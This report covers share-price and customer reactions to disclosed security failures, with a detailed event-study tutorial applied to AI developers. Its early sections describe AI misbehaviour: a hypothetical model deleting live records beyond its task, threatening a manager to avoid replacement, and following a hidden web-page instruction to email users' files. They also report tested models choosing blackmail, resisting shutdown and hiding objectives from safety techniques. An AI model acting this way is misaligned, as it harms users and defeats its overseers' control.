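# How Markets and Customers React to Disclosed Security Failures, and What This Means for AI Developers

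## Failures, disclosures and the penalties that can follow

Companies that hold other people's data, or sell software that other people rely on, eventually have to decide what to say about a security failure. Some announce it themselves, while others wait until a journalist, a customer or an attacker makes it public. The law requires companies to disclose some failures. Since the early 2000s, researchers in economics, accounting and information systems have studied whether a firm's shares fall after a failure, whether its customers leave and whether it behaves any better. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face the same decision about the misbehaviour of the models they sell, a newer kind of failure with far fewer studies to guide them. How much of the older evidence applies to them depends on a few distinctions that news reports tend to blur.

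### What can fail

A data breach is unauthorised access to information that a firm holds, usually about its customers. It is an event with a date and, usually, victims. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. It may exist for years before anyone notices it, and the vendor can often announce it together with the update that removes it. One incident can involve both, as when attackers use a flaw in one company's software to access another company's customer records. The first company then has to explain the vulnerability, and the second has to explain the breach.

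A model failure is harmful, insecure or unsanctioned behaviour by an AI model, in use or in testing. Behaviour is unsanctioned if nobody with the authority to approve it did so. From here on, "AI developer" means a company that trains the most capable models, not one that only uses them. Model failure is a broad category. To illustrate five quite different kinds, suppose that an invented developer, Tarnfield, sells a model named Osprey.

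1. A breach of the developer's own systems: intruders get into Tarnfield's servers and copy a month of customers' conversations with Osprey.
2. A security flaw in the model: a sentence hidden in a web page can make Osprey email the user's files to a stranger.
3. Harmful output to users: Osprey recommends ten times the safe dose of a heart medicine, and the user takes it.
4. An unsanctioned action by the model: a bank asks Osprey to tidy up a test server, and Osprey finds a password and deletes records from a live one.
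5. A bad result from the developer's own testing: Tarnfield's staff stage a fictional office in which Osprey is about to lose its job to a newer model, Osprey threatens the fictional manager, and Tarnfield publishes the transcript.

The theft of conversations is an ordinary data breach at an AI company, and Osprey played no part in it. It belongs on the list because customers and reporters will still treat it as the AI company's failure, and because the research on data breaches applies to it almost unchanged. The hidden sentence case closely resembles an ordinary software vulnerability. However, a software vendor can usually find the faulty lines of code and rewrite them, but a model learns its behaviour in training, so there may be no faulty line to find, and further training may make the problem rarer without eliminating it.

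Published test results have the weakest parallel in the older literature. Firms routinely hire people to break into their own networks but rarely publish the findings. AI developers sometimes publish theirs. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes simulated scenarios in which some of the 16 models tested, which came from several developers, chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a further report on its own models. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), two of the company's Claude models had, in certain tests, knowingly given small amounts of help to efforts towards chemical weapons. Anthropic rated the risk as low but not negligible. The company had no victim to notify in either case.

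Misuse by customers is harder to place in this list. In September 2026, according to the Florida radio station WDBO, Anthropic reported that spyware vendors, state-sponsored propagandists and others had misused its models, and that some users had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. A model that refuses such a request has not failed, but if it complies, the case counts here as harmful output, even though the person harmed is not the user.

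### How the news gets out

A failure can become public in three ways. The firm may choose to report it (voluntary disclosure), an outsider such as a researcher, reporter, victim or competitor may reveal it (third-party disclosure), or the firm may report it under a legal duty (compulsory disclosure). An employee who goes to the press without permission counts as an outsider here, because the firm did not choose the timing or the wording.

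*Agentic Misalignment* was both a voluntary and a third-party disclosure, because Anthropic tested its own model, Claude, alongside models from its rivals OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A researcher comparing the consequences of the two kinds of disclosure would have to enter the report twice, as voluntary for Anthropic and as third-party for the other firms.

Findings that are already public can also reappear later in compulsory disclosures. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, US securities law required it to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets, telling buyers what could go wrong. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reported that the prospectus includes "attempts to resist shutdown" and "behavior resembling blackmail" among the things that Anthropic's models had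 done in testing. Anyone who followed the field had known about the blackmail experiments for well over a year, so investors had little reason to react, and a calm market after such a filing is weak evidence that they do not care about the content.

A legal duty to disclose a risk also doesn't determine how much a company emphasizes it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's whole filing and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Companies may feel pressure to make voluntary disclosures, too. Anthropic published its September report on misuse two days after one of its researchers publicly resigned over safety, and a few weeks before the prospectus. It is unclear whether either event affected the timing, but a company that expects awkward questions has more reason to disclose a problem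 before it is asked than one that expects the problem to stay unknown.

### Failure cost and disclosure penalty

People often confuse the failure cost with the disclosure penalty. The failure cost is the loss a firm suffers once a failure is known, however it became known. The disclosure penalty is the loss the firm suffers because it reported the failure, compared with what it could expect if it had stayed silent. A negative penalty means that reporting left the firm better off.

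Suppose Tarnfield has a market value of $100 billion. Its engineers discover the flaw that lets an attacker steal files with a hidden sentence. Tarnfield reports it, and over the next few days its shares fall by 3% more than general market movements would explain, so the failure cost is $3 billion. A headline saying that honesty cost Tarnfield $3 billion would be wrong, or at least unsupported.

The disclosure penalty depends on what Tarnfield would have lost by staying silent. Suppose an outsider might have exposed the flaw within a year, and that exposure would have cost Tarnfield $6 billion, because thieves would have had longer to use the flaw and customers resent learning about it from an outsider. Suppose also that Tarnfield would have lost nothing if nobody had exposed it. The expected loss from silence is the chance of exposure multiplied by $6 billion, and the disclosure penalty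 is $3 billion minus that expected loss.

| Chance that an outsider exposes the flaw | Loss after reporting | Expected loss from silence | Disclosure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.0bn | $1.2bn | $1.8bn |
| 50% | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | zero |
| 80% | $3.0bn | $4.8bn | −$1.8bn (a reward) |

The share price falls by 3% in every row, so someone who watches only the price cannot tell whether disclosure was costly or profitable. That depends on a column that nobody observes. Tarnfield's managers can at least guess at the chance of exposure. Outsiders mostly cannot, and datasets leave out firms that successfully keep their failures secret.

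The example is crude in places. A company can lose money even if a flaw stays secret, since thieves may keep using it. Where the law requires reporting, fines for concealment raise the cost of exposure above $6 billion, so reporting makes financial sense even at a lower chance of being caught. Investors may also have already assumed that a company like Tarnfield has a few unreported flaws, in which case its share price reflected part of the loss before any announcement. These complications do not justify the headline, and they add to what one would need to know before writing it.

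Both quantities include only the firm's losses. The harm to the user who took ten times the safe dose adds to Tarnfield's failure cost only to the extent that it leads to a lawsuit, a lost customer or action by a regulator. A serious failure can therefore have a small failure cost.

### Who can impose a penalty, and what they can see

Investors, customers, courts and governments can all penalise a firm for a failure or reward it for candour, and they act on very different information.

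Investors can react to public information within minutes. They rarely suffer from the failure itself, so they have to judge how everybody else will respond. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the ways a model failure could affect shareholders: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and damaged trust among business customers. Nearly all of these depend on other people's decisions, so a share price after a failure reflects a quick forecast, based on little information, of what customers, courts and governments will do later. Insurance may not limit the losses either. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

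Customers see only their own dealings with a supplier. A bank knows whether Osprey deleted its records, and a large buyer can run its own tests or write audit rights into a contract, but neither will learn what Osprey did to other customers unless somebody tells them. Customers can punish a supplier without leaving, by putting off a purchase or demanding stronger guarantees. Anthropic named both possibilities in its prospectus when it described the effects of its dispute with the Pentagon. Such penalties are hard to pick out in sales figures, where other causes could easily mask a modest loss of trust after a disclosure. Mowshowitz, for example, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to several unpopular models, a strong competing product and trouble over data retention, with the time of year as another possible cause.

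Courts learn about a failure only after someone sues. They can then learn more than any customer or shareholder, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal emails and test records, but the process is slow and often takes years. This matters to a firm deciding whether to report a flaw, because a record showing that engineers knew about it in March and told nobody until November may do more damage in court than the flaw itself would have done.

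Governments have the widest set of tools. Officials can demand documents, write new rules and stop buying. The Pentagon dispute shows how far a government can go when it stops buying, although it began with a disagreement over permitted uses, not a model failure. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Politicians also read disclosures written for other audiences. After the prospectus appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the risks in it called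 for more scrutiny before they reached the public markets.

All four parties depend on what the developer can detect, because a company cannot disclose a failure it has not noticed. That ability is limited. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment, roughly whether they pursue the goals their makers intended, might decline. Outside access is a partial remedy. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access on the same level as employees. In the terms of the Tarnfield example, a company that does this raises its chance of exposure and so has less reason to stay silent.

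One firm's failure can also harm other firms. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists a serious safety incident at another developer among the risks in the prospectus. Economists use the word "spillover" for the effect of one firm's news on the value of its competitors, suppliers or investors. A spillover could also benefit a rival if the failed firm's customers move to it.

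### Which developers have a share price

Most of the older research relies on share prices, because they update all day and anyone can look them up. This method has only recently become useful for studying AI developers.

| Developer | Shares on the public market | What else the share price reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google, Gemini) | since 2004, originally as Google | search, advertising, cloud computing, phones |
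| Microsoft | since 1986 | office software, cloud computing, games |
| Meta (Llama) | since 2012, originally as Facebook | social networks and advertising |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI, Grok) | since June 2026 | rockets and satellites |
| Anthropic (Claude) | since 19 November 2026 | very little |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | none | |

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have long share price histories, but a model failure is a small event in such large businesses. SpaceX has the same problem and a shorter price history. It merged with xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an investor who sells SpaceX shares on the day of a Grok failure may well be reacting to news about the rocket business.

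Anthropic is the first developer whose shares are mainly a bet on its models. It sold them at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. By 4 December they had traded for only eleven days, which is very little data, and the price had moved sharply in that time. On the second morning the shares fell by more than 10% before the market opened. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, describes a worldwide sell-off that morning and reports that Apple was planning its own AI agent. Attributing that fall to a safety disclosure because the dates matched would have been a mistake. The shares then rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, attributes the rise to their inclusion in a major share index and news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards.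 If Pejic is right about the encryption news, investors responded to a potentially dangerous capability by buying shares.

Anthropic's size also makes a share-price reaction hard to measure. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a failure that cost it $1.5 billion would reduce that value by 0.1%, or about eight cents a share. Statistical methods for measuring share-price reactions are designed to isolate such effects, but with a single event they would fail to separate eight cents from a swing of $28 in a week.

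A stock market listing gives a firm continuing duties to report to investors, and shareholders can sue if they believe the company misled them. It may not give those shareholders control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a trust with no financial stake generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders who dislike how Anthropic handles a failure can sell their shares and push the price down, but they cannot outvote the founders.

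OpenAI was still private on 4 December 2026, though it had filed confidentially for a listing by early June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026. He told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" this would be a bad moment, and that the company needed to be able to take decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Private investors put a value on OpenAI only when it raises money. That value was $852 billion in March, and by December Pejic was writing of a reduced private target of $1.25 trillion. Too much happened between those two figures to attribute a share of the change to any one failure or disclosure. Prediction markets can partly fill this kind of gap. Before Anthropic listed, Mowshowitz used them to estimate that its third-quarter revenue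 figures had lowered its value by about 4%. For OpenAI, better evidence will have to come from what customers, courts and governments do.

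## How an abnormal share-price return is measured

The Tarnfield example assumed that the company's shares had fallen by 3% more than general market movements would explain. A price chart is not enough to calculate that figure, because it does not show how the shares would have moved without the news. Economists estimate that movement with a method called an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to at least 1933, when James Dolley examined 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, found 565 papers with event-study results in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000. Most of the evidence on share prices after security failures comes from event studies, so it shares the method's weaknesses.

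### From a news item to a cumulative abnormal return

The researcher first identifies the earliest date on which investors could trade on the news, which may be months after the intrusion. If a company publishes after the market closes, the price cannot respond until the next day. If the source is a newspaper story, traders may have heard the news the day before. MacKinlay recommends widening the event window by a day. Collecting the dates can be laborious. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, started from 106,248 headlines that a news service had tagged as cybercrime. After filtering them by software and by hand, they kept 167 incidents at 73 firms.

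The researcher then chooses two periods. The event window is the set of days on which the researcher looks for a reaction, often the day of the news and one day on either side. The estimation window is an earlier period, commonly 120 to 250 trading days, used to estimate how the share normally moves. The two should not overlap, because the reaction to the news would distort that estimate.

Over the estimation window, the researcher fits a straight line known as the market model:

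R = a + bM + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and M is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The slope b is the share's sensitivity to the market. If b = 1.3, a 1% fall in the index normally goes with a 1.3% fall in the share. The constant a is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and e is the residual, the difference between the share's actual return and the return predicted by the line. The standard deviation of the residuals, s, measures the share's ordinary daily noise.

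For each day in the event window, the abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the line predicts from that day's market movement:

AR = R − (a + bM)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. It will rarely be exactly zero even if the news had no effect, so the researcher compares it with its standard error. For a window of L days with independent residuals, the standard error is s × √L, and the test statistic is

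t = CAR / (s × √L)

By convention, a t-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a value that extreme about one time in twenty.

Suppose Tarnfield reports a second flaw. The estimation window gives a = 0, b = 1.3 and s = 2.5%. Over the three-day event window, the market returns −0.8% and Tarnfield's shares return −3.0%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
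|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.3 × −0.8% | −1.04% |
| CAR | −3.0% − (−1.04%) | −1.96% |
| Standard error | 2.5% × √3 | 4.33% |
| t | −1.96 / 4.33 | −0.45 |

The best estimate is that Tarnfield, with a market value of $100 billion, lost almost $2 billion, but a fall of this size is indistinguishable from noise. The abnormal fall would have to be about 8.5%, or $8.5 billion, to be significant at the 5% level.

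A more elaborate model of normal returns would do little to make the result more precise. Researchers often add factors for company size or for the ratio of a firm's accounting value to its market value, but MacKinlay reports that these usually remove little noise. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, are much more critical of the standard models, but they also find them reliable for short windows if the events fall at random times. They are concerned about long windows, volatile markets and events whose timing depends on market conditions. For example, they re-examine an earlier study that used a 2008 announcement about the choice of Treasury Secretary to estimate the value of political connections. The market moved by more than 6% on several of the days studied, so a small error in b could produce a large false effect. When Goldsmith-Pinkham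 and Lyu instead compared the affected firms with a portfolio of other shares that had tracked them beforehand (a "synthetic control"), the effect disappeared.

### Fast prices and early leaks

An event study works only if prices absorb public news quickly. If investors needed months to work out what a breach meant, a three-day window would capture only the start of their reaction. The assumption is usually reasonable for large companies. MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. On the day of a bad announcement, the shares fell on average by 0.68% more than expected, and by another 0.20% the next day. They showed no statistically significant movement over the following week.

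Share prices also react to information leaked before an announcement. In the 20 trading days before those bad announcements, the shares had already fallen 0.86%. A three-day window would have captured only about 1.06 percentage points of the total 1.74-point fall.

Suspicion can lower a share price early even without a leak. If investors already thought it 40% likely that Tarnfield had a flaw that would cost it $3 billion, its market value would be $1.2 billion lower before any announcement, and confirmation would lower it by only another $1.8 billion. The share price of a firm with a poor reputation for security may therefore react little to a serious failure, and a reader comparing CARs across firms could easily mistake that for forgiveness by investors.

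Starting the window earlier captures more of a leak's effect on the price but adds noise. Tarnfield's standard error rises from 4.33% over three days to 8.3% over 11 days and 16% over 41. A drift before the announcement does not prove a leak, because something else may have moved the shares. Shares about to join the S&P 500 tend to rise before the official news, and many people have read this as early buying. The drift disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu accounted for what else was moving those shares.

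### Why researchers pool events

MacKinlay warns that a test with one event is unlikely to be useful. Pooling events helps because chance movements in individual firms' share prices cancel out in an average. Suppose that 100 firms like Tarnfield each report a flaw, on unrelated dates, and that their average CAR is also −1.96%. The standard error of the average is 4.33% divided by √100, or 0.433%, so t is −4.5. This is strong evidence of a real effect, although the same fall at one firm was not.

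A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. MacKinlay calculated power for several sample sizes. The table uses his figures for shares whose CARs have a standard deviation of 4%, slightly less than Tarnfield's.

| Number of events | Power if the true effect is 0.5% | Power if it is 1% | Power if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 20 | 9% | 20% | 61% |
| 50 | 14% | 42% | 94% |
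| 100 | 24% | 71% | over 99% |
| 200 | 42% | 94% | over 99% |

Maréchal and colleagues measured an average loss of about 0.8% after cyber incidents. On the same assumptions, a study of 100 incidents would detect an effect of that size only about half the time, so two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same true effect.

Power also depends heavily on how volatile the sampled firms' shares are. Kothari and Warner sorted US-listed shares by volatility over 1990–2002. In the least volatile tenth, 21 firms were enough to detect a one-day effect of 1% nine times out of ten. In the most volatile tenth, even an effect of 5% required 60 firms.

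Low power also exaggerates published effects when people report only the significant results. Tarnfield's test detects a fall only if the estimated fall exceeds 8.5%. If the true fall is 1.96%, that will happen about 7% of the time, and the published figure will then be more than four times the true one. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, argue that low power and unrelated news together bias detected price effects, and therefore damages, upward in court cases.

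A securities-fraud case usually concerns one company's shares on a few dates. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that academics designed event studies for many firms, many events or both. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* found that the standard test performed poorly on US share data from 2000 to 2007. It proposes ranking the firm's own past abnormal returns and checking whether the return on the event day is among the most extreme. With 200 past days, a fall would have to rank roughly among the ten worst to be significant at the 5% level. This test does not assume that returns follow a bell curve, but it does not reduce the noise in them, so a 2% fall in a volatile share is still an ordinary daily movement.

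### Two corrections to the standard error

The t-statistic of −4.5 for the 100 firms also depends on the assumptions that their shares were no more volatile in the event window than before it and that their abnormal returns were independent of each other. If either assumption fails, the average CAR can still be right, but the standard error is too small, so the result looks more certain than it is.

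Volatility usually rises around an event. The same kind of flaw may ruin one firm's prospects and hardly affect another's, so abnormal returns vary more across firms than on quiet days. Economists call the extra variation event-induced variance. Boehmer, Musumeci and Poulsen (1991), in *Event-study methodology under conditions of event-induced variance*, drew 250 random samples of 50 shares and gave each share an artificial reaction that averaged zero but doubled the variance of its return. A sound test at the 5% level should have falsely detected an effect in about 5% of the samples, but the traditional test did so in 20.8%.

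They proposed dividing each firm's abnormal return by that firm's normal volatility, which stops the most volatile shares from dominating the average. The researcher then calculates the standard error of the average from how widely these standardised returns vary across firms in the event window, rather than from the earlier, calmer period. If the event doubled the variance for the 100 firms, the standard error would grow by a factor of √2 and t would shrink from −4.5 to −3.2. The correction cannot be used for a single firm, because there is no variation across firms to measure.

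Abnormal returns can also be correlated across firms, which makes their average less precise. Suppose that 100 software companies disclose on the same day that they used the same faulty component. If software shares fall that day for some other reason, all 100 abnormal returns will include that fall, and averaging cannot remove it. When the average correlation between pairs of abnormal returns is r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for n independent firms. With r = 0.02 and n = 100, the multiple is 2.98, so the average is only as precise as one from about 34 independent firms.

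Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, adapted the test of Boehmer and colleagues to allow for this. They multiply its t by

√[(1 − r) / (1 + (n − 1)r)]

The denominator is the multiple just described. The numerator is needed because correlated returns bunch together, which makes the variation across firms look smaller than it is. With r = 0.02 and n = 100, the factor is 0.57, which changes t from −4.5 to −2.6. If the event had also doubled the variance, t would be about −1.8 and no longer significant at the 5% level.

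Correlations this small are realistic. In their earlier working paper, *Event-Study Methodology*, Kolari and Pynnönen drew shares from a single electronics industry, where the average correlation was 0.033 after they removed the market's movement. With 50 firms sharing an event date, the test of Boehmer and colleagues gave a false alarm 24.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the corrected version.

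However, the size of the correction depends on whether the firms share event dates. In the derivation, the correlation between firms is zero when their events fall on non-overlapping days. Kothari and Warner call this correlation "largely irrelevant" for short windows when events do not cluster in time. For 100 breaches scattered over ten years, −4.5 would be much closer to the correct value than −2.6.

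In the most sceptical study of cyber incidents, Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both event-induced variance and correlation between firms' returns. Across 126 incidents between 2013 and 2022, with an average correlation of 0.012, the corrections moved t from −2.58 to −1.23. They justify the correlation correction by the similarity of the firms and the possibility that an incident moves the whole market. But most incidents spread over nine years do not share a date, so the full correction is probably too harsh. If they used n = 126 in the formula, the correlation correction multiplied t by about 0.63, and removing it would bring t back to about −1.95, almost exactly at the conventional significance threshold. The correction for event-induced variance alone would therefore still weaken the result, but leave its significance unclear.

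### Other news and a benchmark that moves

A company may publish its earnings or replace its chief executive in the same three days as it reports a breach. Researchers call this confounding news. With a large sample, they can drop the affected events or hope that the good and bad surprises cancel out. They can do neither with a single event, but Brav and Heaton complain that some courts expect experts to divide the price fall neatly between its causes.

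For the effects of other news to cancel out across a sample, the timing of disclosures must also be random, which is doubtful when disclosure is voluntary. A firm that can choose its day may report a flaw alongside strong earnings, or when investors are preoccupied with bigger news. If many firms do this, a larger sample won't remove the bias.

Some researchers compare a share with an index of its own industry, which assumes that the firm's news did not move the index. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give examples in which it did. When Intel disclosed delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply, while those of its rival AMD rose because investors expected AMD to benefit. An index containing AMD would have overstated industry conditions, which would have raised Intel's expected return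 and made its abnormal loss look too large.

If an event moves other companies' shares in the same direction, comparing a company with an index that includes them understates the effect. When US regulators approved Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021, the shares of Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose too. Including Lilly in the index would have made Biogen's abnormal return look smaller.

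Both distortions could arise after a model failure. Suppose customers leave Tarnfield for its rivals, whose gains lift the industry index by 1%. With b = 1.3 measured against that index, Tarnfield's expected return is 1.3 points too high, so the calculation overstates its loss by 1.3 points. If the failure instead makes investors doubt AI products in general and the index falls by 2%, the calculation understates Tarnfield's loss by 2.6 points.

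AI news can also move the share prices of companies clearly outside the developer's industry. Johannesson and colleagues cite February 2026, when Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work and the shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. As checks, they suggest removing the affected rivals from the index, using only a broad market index, or examining prices minute by minute. A broad index only partly solves the problem for AI developers, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest companies in it.

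### Following a share for a year

A three-day window cannot show whether a firm recovers or slowly loses customers. Some researchers therefore follow the shares for a year or more and calculate a buy-and-hold abnormal return. They compound the share's returns over the period, as an investor who bought and waited would experience them, and subtract the compounded return on an index or a similar firm:

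BHAR = (1 + R₁)(1 + R₂)…(1 + R_T) − (1 + B₁)(1 + B₂)…(1 + B_T)

where B is the return on the comparison and T is the number of periods. The measure is intuitive, but small errors add up. Kothari and Warner put the expected return on a typical share at about 0.05% a day. If a researcher's estimate is wrong by half of that, the error is trivial over three days but comes to about 6% over a year of 250 trading days. Errors of that size could easily swamp the effect of a breach.

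Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show that comparing a share's buy-and-hold return with an index's can suggest that an event did damage when it had no effect. This happens because volatility reduces compound returns. A share that gains 10% one day and loses 10% the next has an average daily return of zero, but its holder is down 1%. An index loses less in this way because the movements of its members partly cancel out. Measured in logarithms, a share with a daily standard deviation of 2.8% loses about 10% a year to volatility, while an index with a daily standard deviation of 1% loses little more than 1%.

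Comparing the breached firm with a single similar firm, if one exists, avoids much of this problem, but the result then also depends on what happens to the other firm. Long windows also bring back the correlation between firms, because the one-year windows for two breaches six months apart overlap by half a year. Kothari and Warner cite average correlations of 0.02 to 0.03 for annual buy-and-hold returns. At a correlation of 0.02, a test that treats 100 firms as independent overstates the t-statistic by a factor of 1.73.

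### Shares without a history

A newly listed share has too short a price history to provide a usable estimation window. Suppose that only ten daily returns are available for a share with Tarnfield's noise, and that the market's daily standard deviation is 1%. If the fitted b is 1.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.2, so the share might not move with the market at all, or might move three times as much. With 250 returns, the interval would be roughly 1.0 to 1.6. With ten returns, the standard error of a is about 0.8% a day, or 2.4% over a three-day window, which is more than the abnormal return in the worked example.

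For new listings, MacKinlay describes a fallback that researchers use, which sets a = 0 and b = 1, so that the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. If Tarnfield's true b were 1.3, this would give a CAR of −2.2% instead of −1.96%, a tolerable error. But if the market fell by 5% during the window, the error would be 1.5 percentage points. The fallback also leaves the researcher without a reliable s, because ten days are too few to show how noisy the share normally is, and the first days after a listing may not be normal.

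There is no agreed minimum number of daily returns for the estimation window. Boehmer and colleagues required at least 50 before they included a share in their simulations, and Kolari and Pynnönen used the same rule. Anthropic's shares will not have that many until early February 2027.

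## Share prices after data breaches

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) published the first event study of cyberattacks, covering 43 attacks on 38 US companies between 1995 and 2000. They collected the cases from newspapers and measured abnormal returns over the three days centred on each attack. Across all 43 attacks, they found only limited evidence of a loss. In the 11 cases where attackers gained access to confidential data, share prices fell, and the drop was highly statistically significant. There was no significant reaction to the other 32, which included attacks that only knocked a website offline.

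Eleven cases is a small sample, and other early studies disagreed on whether the type of attack mattered. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) reviewed this research for the US Congress in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*. One of the studies, by Cavusoglu and colleagues, found an average loss of 2.1% after 66 breaches, and attacks that blocked access to a website caused about the same loss as more intrusive ones. Another, by Garg and colleagues, found a loss of 4.5% by the third day across 22 incidents, but 15% when financial data, mostly credit card details, was stolen. However, according to Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Garg's comparison of card theft with the theft of other customer information used only eight incidents.

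Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011), three of the four researchers on the 2003 study, repeated the analysis over a longer period. They found a significant loss across all breaches, with the largest losses after attacks on availability, which stop customers from using a service. This is nearly the reverse of the 2003 result. Both results could be correct for their periods, since an outage matters more to a company that takes its orders online, but the ranking of small subgroups can also easily change by chance.

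Share prices do not always move measurably when confidential information is exposed. *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, 2015) covers 27 cases in which newspapers linked publicly traded companies to surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The average abnormal return on the day of the news was −0.27%, which was not statistically significant in a t-test.

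### Smaller losses in larger samples

Gordon and colleagues also found that losses became significantly smaller after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. They suggest that companies had become better at recovering from breaches, or that investors had stopped expecting customers to leave. The early samples also contained many internet companies, whose shares were unusually volatile in those years. In the study by Cavusoglu and colleagues, 31 of the 66 breaches were at firms that did almost all their business online.

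Later research does not show a steady decline in share-price reactions to breaches. *Regulation of data breach publication*, a study of US healthcare, reviews the evidence on how these reactions have changed over time. Yayla and Hu found weaker reactions in 2001–2006 than in 1994–2000. McShane and Nguyen found that reactions grew more negative from 2007 to 2013, then weakened, and some turned positive. Maréchal and colleagues found no trend between 2012 and 2022.

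Sample size matters at least as much as date when comparing studies of share prices after data breaches. Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) examined 827 disclosures by 417 US companies and found an average loss of less than 0.3%. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found a similar average loss across 776 incidents.

| Study | Incidents | Average abnormal return |
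|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 22 | −4.5% by the third day |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 66 | −2.1% over two days |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 | −0.9% over three days |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 | −0.3% over three days |
| Richardson and colleagues | 827 | a loss of under 0.3% |

A pattern like this often points to publication bias, in which small studies that find nothing go unpublished and the exaggerated results remain. The table can't prove this happened, because the smallest studies are also the oldest. Some researchers also published null results. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significantly negative returns, either overall or by type of breach, firm or period.

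The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference. Kannan and colleagues compared breached companies with similar firms, as did Richardson and colleagues, whereas most researchers use a broad market index. Similar firms have the same weakness as an industry index, because the breach can move their shares too. But researchers who use a broad index may attribute to the breach a fall that hit the industry for some other reason.

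A meta-analysis of 63 studies, covering 20,936 breach announcements in total, found a significant fall in share prices on average. The size of the fall varied with the type of breach, its date, the country and the size of the firm. The total almost certainly includes many of the same breaches several times, so the evidence is less broad than it looks. Many US studies draw on the same database, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which listed 5,331 breaches between 2005 and early 2017. Only 344 of those were at public companies with usable data.

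Pooling published results does not remove publication bias either, because the pool also lacks the unpublished studies. The bias could be large. *Financial Crime and Punishment*, a meta-analysis of 480 estimates from 111 studies on the related subject of financial crimes disclosed by listed companies, concluded that the published losses were exaggerated more than threefold. Researchers who study breaches use the same method and face the same incentives, though this does not establish that their results are exaggerated as much. If they were, a published average loss of 1% would correspond to a true loss of about 0.3%, close to the losses in the two largest samples in the table.

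### Two studies of the same decade

Two studies of US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022 appear to contradict each other. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali took their incidents from RepRisk, a commercial database that tracks news about corporate misconduct and other business risks. They found an average loss of 0.15% on the day of the news and 0.30% over three days, both significant at the 5% level. Maréchal and colleagues found a three-day loss of 0.89%, about three times as large, but concluded that it was not significant after correcting the standard errors.

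The smaller loss is the statistically significant one because the larger sample measures it more precisely. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.57% to −0.04%. For Maréchal and colleagues, the interval runs from about −1.8% to zero, even before the corrections. A true average loss of 0.5% would be inside both intervals. If the true loss were only 0.3%, a study with a sample as noisy as that of Maréchal and colleagues would detect it about one time in ten, so their null result is weak evidence that breaches cost shareholders nothing.

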